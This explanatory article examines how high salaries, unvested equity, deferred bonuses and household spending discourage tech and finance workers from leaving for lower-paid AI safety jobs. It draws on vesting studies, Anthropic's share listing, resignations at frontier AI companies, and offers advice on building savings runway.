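# Golden handcuffs: high tech pay and unvested equity as barriers to AI safety careers

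## How pay and unvested equity keep people in a job

Golden handcuffs are pay or benefits that discourage employees from leaving a job, either because they would lose the money by leaving or because they could not match it elsewhere. The earliest known use of the phrase is from 1976. Employers use golden handcuffs mainly for people with scarce skills, whom they expect to be more expensive to replace than to keep. In 1991, for example, Coca-Cola gave its chairman a million shares, worth more than $80 million by the following March, on condition that he stay until April 1996.

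The term "golden handcuffs" comes up often among people who want to work on AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Career advisers at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people find careers with a large social benefit, discuss it. Writers on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, also discuss it. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Both groups distinguish direct work from earning to give. Direct work is a job that addresses a problem directly, such as AI safety research or policy. Earning to give means taking a higher-paid job that does no harm in order to donate a large part of the income.

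AI safety needs machine-learning researchers and software engineers, whom big tech companies, trading firms and AI companies also try to hire. Much of the direct work is in nonprofits, universities and government, which usually pay less. Some of it is inside frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models. Staff there may be paid partly in equity, meaning company shares or rights to shares, which can create a conflict of interest. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* argues that nearly all AI company staff receive a substantial part of their pay this way. That includes the staff who judge whether a new model is safe to release, who could lose a great deal of money if they judge that it is not.

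Salary, unvested equity, deferred pay and rising spending each hold people in a different way.

### High salary

A high salary keeps people in a job only because other jobs pay less. Someone who resigns keeps what they have already earned but loses the difference between the old pay and the new each year they stay in the new job. That difference tends to grow, since staying in the old job usually brings raises and promotions.

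People can start comparing other jobs with a high salary before their careers begin. In *Accounting for Foregone Pay* (2023), the blogger Jeff Kaufman discusses a London trader known as AGB who, with his wife, gave away about £150,000 a year over ten years from a joint income of about £320,000. A single internship in finance had raised AGB's estimate of his earning potential from about £50,000 a year to about £200,000, and he then had to weigh every other career against the higher figure.

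Kaufman adds that the cost of choosing a lower-paid career is hard to measure. Donors can add up their gifts, but people who took a lower-paid job have to guess what they would have earned otherwise.

### Unvested equity

Employees paid partly in equity receive shares, or rights to shares, that become theirs only after set periods of employment, a process called vesting. Vesting schedules in the United States usually run for three to five years. Many begin with a cliff, an initial period of six or twelve months during which no equity vests. Employees who leave normally lose any unvested equity.

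Large listed companies often grant restricted stock units (RSUs), promises to hand over shares on future dates. An RSU has some value as long as the share does. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. An option to buy at $10 yields a gain of $20 if the share rises to $30, but isn't worth exercising if the share falls to $8. Options can keep people in a job even after vesting, because many companies give departing employees only a short time to exercise them. Those leaving a private company may have to find cash to buy shares that are hard to sell.

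A first grant eventually runs out, so employers add refresher grants: further equity grants to current employees, each with its own vesting schedule. Take an illustrative engineer who receives a $100,000 refresher grant every year, each vesting evenly over four years, at a steady share price. Once four grants overlap, the engineer's unvested equity looks like this:

| Grant | Unvested just after the newest grant | Unvested just before the next grant |
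|---|---|---|
| This year's | $100,000 | $75,000 |
| Last year's | $75,000 | $50,000 |
| Two years old | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Three years old | $25,000 | $0 |
| **Total forfeited by leaving** | **$250,000** | **$150,000** |

Engineers forfeit unvested equity whenever they leave, because new grants replace the ones that vest. An engineer who waits a year for $100,000 to vest will have a new unvested grant by then.

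The $250,000 in unvested equity is mostly pay for work the engineer has not yet done. The four grants would deliver $100,000 over the next year of employment, then $75,000, $50,000 and $25,000 over the following three. An engineer who leaves stops earning that money but also stops doing the work, so leaving is quite different from losing $250,000 of savings. A sensible comparison sets total pay in the old job against total pay in the new one for each future year. Treating the equity as a one-off loss and also including it in the yearly pay cut counts it twice.

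Some vesting schedules are exceptions to this rule. With a one-year cliff on a $400,000 four-year grant, an employee who leaves after eleven months gets no equity, losing roughly $92,000 in pay for past work. Back-loaded schedules have a similar effect. Amazon has used one that gives a new employee 5% of the grant after one year, another 15% after two, and the remaining 80% in equal parts in years three and four, so a person halfway through the four years owns only a fifth of the shares.

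Unvested equity is hardest to leave behind when the share price has risen since the grant. A $400,000 four-year grant pays $100,000 a year at the original price, but $300,000 a year if the price triples. A new employer who thinks an engineer's work merits $100,000 a year in equity will offer that amount at today's prices, so the engineer would lose $200,000 a year by switching jobs. That difference comes from the timing of the original grant. *The AI boom is keeping employees well paid*, a news summary that draws on the pay-tracking site Levels.fyi, reports that an Nvidia employee's $420,000 package from 2023 later rose to almost $2 million.

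Employers like this property because it raises pay at about the time rivals start making offers, with no need to renegotiate salaries. Chen (2025), in *Employee Stock Options*, a literature review for a Swedish government agency, explains that a boom in an industry tends to lift both its share prices and the outside offers its workers receive. Nonprofit salaries aren't tied to share prices, so a boom widens the pay gap between nonprofits and companies that grant equity.

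The financial incentive to stay can also weaken. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Why techies leave Big Tech* lists steep drops in pay among the reasons for leaving, either because the share price has fallen or because the initial grant has run out after four years. Employees who wait for their equity can also lose it. Chen cites research on 1,245 takeovers of listed US companies, which found that the target's employees had their options cancelled or heavily devalued in 80% of cases. Employees may not allow for such risks. In a 2009 survey that Chen also cites, current and future lower-level managers valued their options above the figure from the standard pricing formula, so employees may overestimate what they would lose by leaving.

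### The evidence that vesting delays departures

It is hard to show that vesting keeps anyone in a job, because companies may set longer vesting periods in good times, when their executives also have more offers, and people who expect to stay may choose employers with long schedules. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner point out in a 2015 draft of *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* that several early studies found no link between unvested equity and executive departures.

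The published version, by Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018), avoids the problem by using a change in an accounting rule. In December 2004 US standard-setters adopted FAS 123-R, which made companies record stock options as an expense, including old options that had not yet vested. Companies could avoid the expense on the old options by letting them vest immediately, and 723 did. This brought chief executives' vesting dates forward by an average of 19 months. A chief executive who left could now keep another $0.8 million in options, about a year's worth of equity pay.

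The deadline for letting options vest early fell in 2005 for some companies and 2006 for others, depending on when their fiscal year ended. Companies had set their fiscal years long before anyone knew of the rule, so the split between the two groups was close to random. Departure rates in the two groups were similar beforehand, then rose in the first group and, a year later, in the second. A one-standard-deviation increase in the fraction of options that vested early raised voluntary departures among chief executives from 5% to 21.2%. Among a wider set of top executives, departures rose from 8.8% to 21.3%. The effect was larger for chief executives who would otherwise have waited longer for their options to vest, or whose options were further in profit.

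Two further results support this explanation. Jochem and colleagues report in the draft that outside directors, who held little unvested equity, did not leave in greater numbers. After losing executives, companies raised the pay of those who remained by 11% relative to similar companies that lost nobody, which suggests that vesting had kept some people's pay below what they could earn elsewhere.

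For ordinary staff the effect is smaller and mostly temporary. *The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) followed US workplaces after companies made large option grants to employees in general, with options that typically vested in three years. Yearly departures fell by about 2% of the workforce during those three years. If a typical company loses 20% of its staff a year and half its staff hold options, that is a fifth of normal turnover among the recipients. The fall appeared only where the stock market had done well since the grant, which is what we would expect if people stay for the value of their options. In the fourth year 87% of the reduction reversed, so out of every hundred employees, roughly six fewer left during vesting and five more left the year after.

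In *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026) used employee-level records to check whether resignations clustered just after vesting dates. The quit rate of option holders rose by 88% to 239% shortly after vesting, which they interpret as a delay in leaving of three to five months. The pattern appeared only among people who left voluntarily, and it grew with the value of the options. Chen lists the sample as US-listed Chinese firms from 1999 to 2014.

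These numbers apply only loosely to AI researchers. The executive study measures the response of companies that reacted to one accounting deadline, and of people whose unvested equity was a large part of their wealth. A senior researcher at a frontier AI company may well be in the same position as those people, but an engineer with ordinary refresher grants is more like the employees in the other two studies. All three studies concern options, which can become worthless in a slump, whereas RSUs keep some value and so probably keep people in their jobs more consistently. The delay of three to five months also depends on having a vesting date worth waiting for, which someone with four overlapping grants doesn't have.

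Employers use option grants to retain staff who could take valuable knowledge to a competitor, and AI researchers are an obvious example. *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (2020) examines US states that adopted a legal doctrine making employees less likely to move to rival firms. Companies in those states cut option grants to both executives and ordinary employees, especially companies with heavy research spending and rivals nearby. Grants rose again when states later rejected the doctrine.

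Unlike a competitor, a safety nonprofit usually cannot replace forfeited equity with a new grant. Someone who waits for their equity to vest before moving to a nonprofit still faces the pay gap. The studies therefore support the conclusion that vesting delays many departures by months or a few years, but they are much weaker evidence that it stops people from ever leaving for lower-paid work.

### Deferred pay and repayable bonuses

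Deferred compensation is pay for past work that an employer hands over later, often only to people who still work there. The main example is finance, where banks and trading firms pay much of what employees earn in a good year as a bonus, and many hold part of it back for several years, in cash or shares. Regulators also have an interest in deferral, because a bank can cancel a bonus it hasn't yet paid if the deals behind it go wrong. Jochem and colleagues mention proposals to make banks defer executives' bonuses.

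Suppose a firm holds back $90,000 of a trader's bonus every year and releases it in three equal yearly parts. From the third bonus on, the trader has $180,000 outstanding just after each bonus day: $90,000 from the latest bonus, $60,000 from the previous one and $30,000 from the one before that. The total resembles the engineer's unvested shares, but the trader has already done the work for all of it. Forfeiting it is therefore close to losing savings, and the trader should count it as a one-off cost of leaving, on top of any cut in yearly pay.

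Bonuses also affect when people leave. A trader who resigns in November may lose the bonus for eleven months of work, so the natural time to leave is just after bonuses are paid, but that is also when the trader's deferred balance is highest. Whether the trader loses that balance depends on the contract. Some firms cancel deferred pay only if the leaver joins a competitor, so a trader who moves to a safety nonprofit might forfeit nothing.

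Employers pay some signing, relocation and retention bonuses upfront, whereas equity vests over time. If the bonus is repayable, the employee must return it if they leave before an agreed date. An employee who has already spent the money, for example on a deposit for a flat, may go into debt by resigning. Unlike refresher grants, though, a repayable bonus stops tying the employee to the job on the agreed date, unless they accept another one.

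### Lifestyle inflation

Lifestyle inflation, the rise of spending with income, limits how much salary and equity a person can afford to give up by leaving. Restaurant meals and holidays are fairly easy to cut, but a mortgage, childcare and school fees are not, so a household that takes them on comes to need its high income. Equity can make this worse. A family that takes on a mortgage while a tripled share price has raised its vesting equity to $300,000 a year may be unable to make the payments when the grant runs out.

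Peers may matter too. In *Keeping Yourself Giving* (2011), Kaufman worried that people who enter high-paying work in order to donate might at first find living on $30,000 a person generous, then rather minimal once all their colleagues have holiday homes and expensive cars. This was a prediction, as Kaufman knew of nobody from an earlier generation who had even tried to earn as much as possible in order to give it away, and asked readers for examples.

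AGB's decade as a trader is one such example, and it only partly supports the prediction. He too had feared that his colleagues' holidays and phones would lead him to spend more. His household's spending did rise a lot, but he thinks this was mainly because the household grew from one person to five. By his rough figures, about £550,000 of some £3.3 million in gross income went on spending over the ten years. The family's income was in the top 1% of UK households, while its spending, adjusted for family size, was nearer the 90th percentile. He paid no attention to spending in his first few years of work, became much more careful in 2018 and later let it rise again. This is a single, favourable case, since people who give up on donating seldom publish ten years of accounts.

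Even so, his account shows how spending ties a person to a salary. He did not feel comfortable taking a pay cut of well over half without a large buffer of accessible savings. The size of the buffer he needed depends on runway, the number of months a person could live on savings and other support without a salary. Savings of $100,000 last 25 months at $4,000 a month and half as long at $8,000. As AGB's household spent more, a pay cut became harder to take, and preparing for one took longer because each month of runway required more savings.

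In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a researcher moving from a grantmaker to the AI company planned to keep their lifestyle and financial commitments low enough that they could comfortably leave the company or see its equity lose value. They still expected some risk that the money would distort their incentives.

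## How large the pay gap is in AI, and what happens when people leave

### Cash and equity at different employers

Much of the pay gap between a frontier AI company and a safety nonprofit or government institute can come from equity. Nonprofits and governments have no shares to grant, so they pay only salaries. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented example because it had to publish its figures before listing on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Its final prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares under outstanding options and 1.03 billion under RSUs. At the offer price of $83 a share, the gross value of these awards averaged about $43.9 million per employee across some 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026).

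A typical employee could not have collected $43.9 million that day, although Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, called the total a windfall. The figure does not subtract what option holders must pay for their shares. It is also an average, and early employees probably hold far more than recent recruits. It combines grants from several years, some vested and some not, and may include awards that former employees still hold.

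The value of the shares also changes fast. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that they opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $88.30 on Friday 20 November. The average holding therefore lost about $12 million within days.

Cash pay is far smaller. In a reply to Elmore's *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), an EA Forum reader said that employees of leading AI companies earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. At $500,000 a year, an employee would need 88 years to earn $43.9 million in salary. Elmore answered that people who quit could find comparable salaries elsewhere, and the reader replied that their total expected earnings, including equity growth, would still fall in most cases. Both could be right, because another employer can match a salary much more easily than it can match shares that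 have multiplied in value.

Big tech and quantitative finance are the most likely sources of such salaries, but they add different things to them:

| Employer | Cash | Equity | What a leaver may forfeit, besides future salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | Salary, often hundreds of thousands of dollars a year | Options and RSUs, worth a gross average of $43.9 million per employee at Anthropic | Unvested equity |
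| Other big tech companies | Salary and often a bonus | RSUs, with refresher grants | Unvested equity |
| Quantitative trading firms | Salary and a bonus that can be very large | Sometimes part of the deferred bonus | The next bonus and some deferred pay |
| Safety nonprofits | Salary, usually lower | None | Usually nothing |
| Government institutes | Salary, lower than at AI companies | None | Usually nothing |

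Equity at other big tech companies can also grow quickly, as the Nvidia employee's did. But the Nvidia figure is a pay package and Anthropic's average is accumulated wealth, so the two are not directly comparable.

The safety nonprofits include METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, which does technical safety research. The main government bodies include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). 80,000 Hours' career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) recommends working at any of the five. It adds that government bodies are at a disadvantage in recruiting because they cannot pay as much as AI companies, but gives no figure for the difference.

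For an individual, the pay gap depends on how much equity vests each year. A hypothetical researcher who earns $400,000 in salary and $600,000 in vesting shares would give up $800,000 a year by taking a $200,000 nonprofit job, with equity making up three-quarters of the loss. If the share price halved, the gap would fall to $500,000 a year. Someone who compared only the advertised salaries would put it at $200,000 in both cases.

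Moving into safety work does not have to mean a pay cut, because frontier AI companies employ safety researchers. 80,000 Hours lists technical safety research, governance and information security among the most useful roles at these companies, and describes jobs there as highly paid. An engineer who leaves big tech for one of these roles may earn more than before. Someone who moves from another team at the same company normally keeps their unvested equity.

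Safety staff at these companies still have golden handcuffs. If they come to think the company itself is dangerous, they face the same losses as their colleagues if they leave. Applicants may also have to insist on a safety role, as 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risks.

### Leaving late, and not wanting to leave

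80,000 Hours says that pay at frontier AI companies, especially for technical staff, is high enough that some people find it hard to decide to leave. It adds that pay structures often reward staying, at least for the first few years, and that some employees feel constrained by this and stay longer than they think they should.

This describes a delay, as we would expect from the studies of vesting. 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many people delayed leaving or how long they stayed. Its review draws on three surveys of people it regards as experts, but none counted employees who put off resigning. One asked about roles that advance AI capabilities, and the other two were follow-ups.

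Money could also affect whether people think they should leave. 80,000 Hours says one drawback of these jobs is that financial and social incentives might make it harder to think objectively about risks. Employees affected in this way would sincerely believe that staying was right and would not feel held back by their pay, so asking staff whether they feel trapped would not identify them.

The sums at Anthropic are large enough to make this a serious concern. The average employee's awards cover about 528,000 shares, so a $1 change in the share price changes their gross value by about $528,000. Few employees can move the price by themselves, but they and their colleagues all have a reason to hope that the company's plans are sound. 80,000 Hours warns that staff are also selected for their belief in the company's decisions, and advises people to keep friends whose incomes don't depend on the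 company's success. But it doubts that anyone would completely reverse their views, since the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks.

Elmore, who campaigns against training ever larger models before anyone knows they will be safe, goes much further. She argues that anyone who joins a frontier AI company to influence it is deluded and should quit. She says one recruit cannot change a company of a thousand people with duties to investors, and all the influence runs from the company to the recruit. In the replies, she says the greatest harm is silence. People may avoid speaking about the dangers of AI because they have signed confidentiality agreements, want a job at one of the companies, or defer to friends who work there. Most of these pressures are social, so cutting pay would not remove them.

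Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that the advice was overstated and probably harmful, and that his impression of the people involved did not suggest corruption was inevitable. He accepted that some people might keep quiet, but thought the problem was worse among those who want jobs in AI policy. He also thought working at a frontier company can give people more expertise and a better platform for warning the public.

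Another reader, Jason, took no position on whether people should work at the companies. He drew two narrower hypotheses from the post, that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige affect their judgement and that they overestimate their influence on others. He suggested that almost everyone may think they influence others more than others influence them, but across a whole group the influence people exert must equal the influence they receive.

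One reader asked in the replies why companies pay safety-minded staff so much if they contribute as little as Elmore says. Will Aldred answered that these staff could be helping to build profitable AI without making the company any safer. High pay is evidence that the employer values the work, but we can't infer from it whether the work reduces risk.

Nobody in the exchange offered a measurement of the bias, and Elmore acknowledged that she had left out much of her evidence. One public statement counts against the simplest version of her claim. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, even though the company was about to list its shares. *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the post.

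But people can see the danger and still be biased about how to respond. Qureshi introduces a podcast interview with a writer who has spoken off the record to researchers at frontier companies. These researchers acknowledge the risks and build the systems anyway, for reasons that include optimism about humanity, a belief that the technology is inevitable, and fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass". That fear gives people a reason to hold on to equity, because shares in an AI company look like protection to anyone who expects AI to make most labour worthless. Money is therefore more likely to distort a judgement such as "my staying here helps" than one such as "this technology is dangerous". Colleagues can check a technical claim about a model, but it is very hard to check what would have happened if someone had resigned.

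### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI from 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned that September. He was a capabilities researcher, someone who makes models more powerful, and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Deutscher reports that his main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would automatically improve their own abilities. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, adds that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but expected that the pressure to race would lead to corners being cut.

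Coxon told Mills that Anthropic staff had to stay for six months before any equity vested, and he left two months too early to receive any. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. His first shares would have vested in November, the month the company listed. If his grant vested evenly over four years, two more months of work would have earned him an eighth of it.

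Coxon's resignation shows that an approaching vesting date does not keep everyone from leaving, but it is a weak test of golden handcuffs. He still held equity in OpenAI, where he had worked far longer, so following his conscience did not mean giving up all his wealth in AI companies. He had also had only four months to get used to his pay at Anthropic, and most of the equity he gave up was pay for work he had not yet done.

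His beliefs also make him unusual. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Shares that vest over several years are worth less to someone who takes that prospect seriously than to a colleague who expects a long retirement. A better test would be an employee with moderate doubts, no other equity, a mortgage and two years of valuable grants still to vest.

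Mills contrasts Coxon with earlier researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. Their long service is consistent with waiting for equity, but it is poor evidence that pay delayed their resignations, because people also need time to form a view of their employer.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Golden handcuffs normally involve pay that an employee does not yet own. According to 80,000 Hours, before May 2024 employees leaving OpenAI also risked losing vested equity if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. These agreements barred them from criticising the company and even from acknowledging that the agreements existed. OpenAI stopped the practice after a public outcry.

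Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance research at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, refused to sign. He kept his equity in the end, *New York Magazine* reported in October 2026. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the magazine's interviews, warns against portraying people like him as saints who gave up all their wealth. When he refused, though, he could not have known that he would keep his equity.

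Departing employees could keep their vested shares if they signed the agreements and stayed quiet, but anyone who planned to warn the public risked losing those shares in addition to the unvested equity they would forfeit anyway. This risk could also delay a resignation, because someone who had counted on vested shares to support them through a period without a salary could no longer rely on them.

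80,000 Hours thinks a frontier AI company could still put pressure on former staff in other ways. Even without pressure, vested equity can complicate a move to government or an independent evaluator. These employers need staff who can judge AI companies impartially, and may worry about a candidate who still has a financial stake in one. Selling the shares would remove the stake, but staff may have few chances to sell before the company goes public.

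### What former staff say about money

*New York Magazine* interviewed eight people who left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and others thought they could study job losses and social change better from outside. In 不懂经's account, pay comes up much less often than trust in the companies' leaders. Kokotajlo recalled that OpenAI's managers were good at listening to everyone's concerns, agreeing, and then doing nothing.

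Several interviewees describe losses other than money. One compared leaving a frontier company to giving up a nationality. Kokotajlo remembered a researcher telling him that he was nothing now, and asking who would protect him. Coxon said staying had been a way to cope with powerlessness, because he could at least watch the next model being trained. 不懂经 adds that departing researchers lose computing power, inside information and colleagues as well as salary and equity. Even a nonprofit that could match an AI company's pay would struggle to make up for the other losses.

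The interviews also suggest how people justify staying. Kokotajlo used the term "moral debt" for an argument he had heard repeatedly, that a company should first accumulate power and credibility and then use them to do good. Because the good always lies in the future, an employee who accepts the argument never has a set date to leave. A vesting schedule also means there is always a financial reason to stay a little longer, although the interviews do not establish that pay led anyone to accept the argument.

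### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public step towards selling shares, on 26 October. The listing in November gave staff a public market for their shares, but they could sell only in stages because of a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period after a listing.

On the first trading day, MarketWatch reports, directors and officers other than the founders, together with current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares. The draft filing of 10 November limited such sales to 10% of the group's locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Later releases also include shares that belong to other investors:

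| Date | Shares that holders may sell, at most |
|---|---|
| First trading day | 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

More shares follow after later earnings reports, until holders can sell all of them.

Employees who resign during a lock-up keep their vested shares and can sell them when the restriction ends, so a lock-up, unlike vesting, gives them no reason to stay. They still lose their unvested equity, just as they would have before the listing.

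The listing therefore makes it easier for some people to leave. At $83 a share, the first-day allowance was worth about $26 billion. Spread evenly over 5,300 people, that would be $4.9 million each before tax, enough to spend $8,000 a month for about 50 years. Actual holdings are far less even, and the 5,300 include people who no longer work there. Still, many long-serving employees can now sell shares, so those who stayed only because they could not sell no longer have that reason to stay.

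The listing may also make it harder for people with large unvested grants to leave. They can now check every day how much money they would give up, and if the shares keep rising, no nonprofit will be able to offer anything comparable. Earlier research on options found that resignations rise just after vesting dates, so we might expect more departures as employees vest and sell over the coming year. Newer recruits have less reason to leave because most of their equity has not yet vested.

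Anthropic's six-month cliff, as Coxon described it, is at the short end of the usual range. Someone who becomes uneasy after seven months can leave with part of their grant, whereas a twelve-month cliff would make them wait five more months for it. With no cliff, Coxon would have kept roughly four months' worth of equity. Shortening or removing the cliff would not help an employee in their third year, whose unvested equity comes from later parts of the schedule and from refresher grants.

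### The people who stay are missing from the news

Public resignations have become frequent. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", though he did not specify why he was leaving. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in October and called for AI companies to operate like nuclear plants. Coxon urged other researchers to consider whether to stay. Fortune (2026) described employees as "breaking ranks".

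These cases are a selected sample. Journalists write about people who resign and explain why in public, and seldom about people who consider resigning but stay because of their unvested equity. The sample would also miss former OpenAI staff who signed non-disparagement agreements before May 2024, and engineers who never applied to a nonprofit because they had seen the salary. A run of resignations is therefore consistent with golden handcuffs being weak enough that many people leave, or strong enough to keep everyone except the wealthy and the unusually determined.

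To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know how many employees wanted to leave, when they first wanted to, and how much unvested equity they held at the time. Companies have the equity records, and studies of vesting dates show what economists can learn from them. Only a confidential survey repeated over several years could supply the rest, and it would still miss employees whose pay had already led them to believe they ought to stay.

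## How to plan a move to lower-paid safety work

People can loosen golden handcuffs years before they apply for a lower-paid job, because how hard it is to leave depends on household spending as well as pay. The usual advice is to keep spending well below income, save enough to live on between jobs, agree at home on the lowest acceptable pay, try out the work before resigning, set a leaving date and negotiate the offer. Every step fails for some people, most often because of dependants, visas, health insurance or debt.

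### Keep spending well below income

A household that cuts its spending by $1,000 a month can save that amount while the well-paid job lasts, and can later accept a job that pays $1,000 a month less. Cutting back is easiest before the household takes on a large mortgage.

One couple in the effective altruism community began paying themselves a fixed living allowance when their joint income was very low. Their savings and donations grew as their incomes rose. One of them credits low spending, more than savings, for their willingness to take risks on startups and accept big pay cuts at nonprofits. Living in a country with reasonable public healthcare also helped.

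Frugality can go too far. One retired tech worker had kept costs down while their salary rose from $50,000 to over $250,000. While working for a nonprofit at reduced pay, they spent seven years in a dilapidated cottage with a broken furnace, where a T-shirt fell onto a space heater and nearly started a fire. They were saving more than $20,000 a year during that period and would not make the same choice again. Housing is usually the best place to economise, since a slightly nicer flat can cost far more than years of small treats, but the flat must be safe. Families who already live modestly or support relatives may have no large expenses left to cut.

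Some people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work, doubt that saving makes sense. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* recommends taking the family trip to Italy now, because by 2040 people will probably be either much richer or dead. A reader replied that invested savings might grow enormously by then. This disagreement is about money for the distant future, so it matters little for savings someone plans to live on next year.

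### Build runway

The standard advice on runway comes from 80,000 Hours. *Why even our readers should save enough to live for 6-24 months* (2015) suggests that most of the people the organization advises save at least 6 to 12 months of living expenses, and as much as 12 to 24 months for flexibility. The first few months of savings cover illness or job loss. The rest pays for options that nobody else will fund, such as the year one software engineer took off to read about AI before moving into academic research on it.

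80,000 Hours tells people without this basic insurance to cut their donations or look for better-paid work until they have it. It is less sure how far they should go to build up the extra months, and it recommends against cutting donations to zero because it wants people to keep the habit of giving.

Its worked example is Stephanie, a software engineer who might want to found a startup. She takes home $5,000 a month, spends $2,000 and has $8,000 saved, enough for four months at her current spending. If she lost her job, she could save $700 a month by renting out her room and moving in with her partner, and another $300 by cutting back on restaurants, the gym and holidays. She would then spend $1,000 a month, and her savings would last eight months.

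Stephanie wants three months of runway in case she loses her job. To try a startup, she wants another 15 months, which would give her a year to test the idea and three months to find work if it fails. At $1,000 a month, 18 months of runway costs $18,000, which is $10,000 more than she has. She decides to save an extra 10% of her income, $500 a month, for 20 months.

The plan depends heavily on her partner. If they separated and she had to keep spending $2,000 a month, her $18,000 would last only nine months. But she may not need to wait 20 months, because her pay exceeds her spending by $3,000 a month. If she could save all of that, she would have the $10,000 in under four months.

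80,000 Hours also considers pooling savings as a cheaper alternative to saving individually. If four people each have a one-in-four chance of losing their job in a year, and each would then need $20,000, they could each put $5,000 into a shared fund. On average, one of them would need it. But even if their risks were independent, there would be about a 26% chance that two or more lost their jobs and the fund ran short, and tech layoffs tend to come in waves. Someone would also have to decide who deserves a payout, and a person who resigned would have a weak claim. People planning to leave therefore mostly have to save for themselves.

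Six months of savings looks like too little for a move into AI safety. In *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, a late-career professional describes reviewing 73 openings in the first four months of 2025, applying for 27 and completing seven work tests, and carrying on despite 50 rejections. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on interviews with experienced professionals and hiring organisations, reports that one senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. These searches may be unusually hard, but someone who resigns before applying should probably plan for a year without pay.

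The savings should also be kept somewhere safe. A reader of *Having a savings target seems important*, an EA Forum post, points out that people are most likely to lose their jobs when markets are down, which is a bad time to have to sell shares. Their employer's shares are an especially poor choice for staff at an AI company, as the fall in Anthropic's share price just after its listing showed.

### Saving before giving

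EA Forum users disagree about how much people should save before they donate. One proposes that newcomers to effective altruism give only about 1% of their disposable income and save at least 10% of their net income until they can live comfortably on savings for 12 to 36 months without moving in with their parents. The same user recalls, without being certain of the source, a story about someone at a hedge fund who donated everything they earned, then quit to start a charity project and had to ask the community for money.

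An objector replied that the average American gives about 2% of income, so a movement whose members gave 1% might look bad to outsiders. Many members joined because they admired people who lived frugally and gave 10% or more. People who promise to save now and give later also might not keep that promise.

Putting savings ahead of donations seems right for someone with a definite move in mind. If Stephanie had been giving away 10% of her take-home pay, cutting this to 1% would free $450 a month, nearly all of the $500 she needs. Charities would receive $9,000 less over the 20 months, a modest cost if the savings let her spend years on more useful work.

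The objector's worry is a good reason to decide in advance how much money is enough. One commenter on the savings-target post has friends in the San Francisco Bay Area who seem to want about $10 million before they think about donating, or perhaps $30 million if they have children. The commenter expects those figures to rise if the friends earn more. The post recommends setting an explicit target based on a likely plan, such as three years in a public-sector job at half the current salary, and keeping the emergency fund separate. Once people reach the target, they can donate more and stop worrying about money.

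### A household leaving big tech

An illustrative household has $120,000 saved and spends $9,000 a month. After one partner leaves big tech for a safety nonprofit, the household will take home a total of $7,000 a month.

| Monthly spending | Savings last, with no income | Monthly gap in the new job | Savings cover the gap for |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 | 13 months | $2,000 | 5 years |
| $8,000 | 15 months | $1,000 | 10 years |
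| $7,000 | 17 months | None | No need to draw on them |

The household can afford the new job for five years without changing how it lives, and indefinitely if it cuts spending to $7,000 a month. A long period without pay would use up its savings faster. Six months with no income would take $54,000, and the remaining $66,000 would cover the $2,000 monthly gap between pay and spending for less than three years. A full year with no income would leave $12,000, enough to cover the gap for six months.

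Under the savings-target method, the household needs $72,000 to cover three years of the gap and $54,000 for an emergency fund of six months' spending, a total of $126,000. It is $6,000 short and could reasonably start applying now.

Health insurance could change these figures, particularly in the United States, where many families get it through an employer. If the new employer's plan cost $1,000 a month more, the savings would cover the gap for 40 months instead of 60, and cutting spending to $7,000 would no longer close the gap. It also makes sense to look for private disability insurance before resigning. Readers of the savings-target post found that private policies in the US often exclude past health problems and cost proportionally more for people on lower incomes.

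Debt repayments count as spending and continue when the salary stops. Someone with high-interest debt is usually better off paying it off than saving a second year of living expenses.

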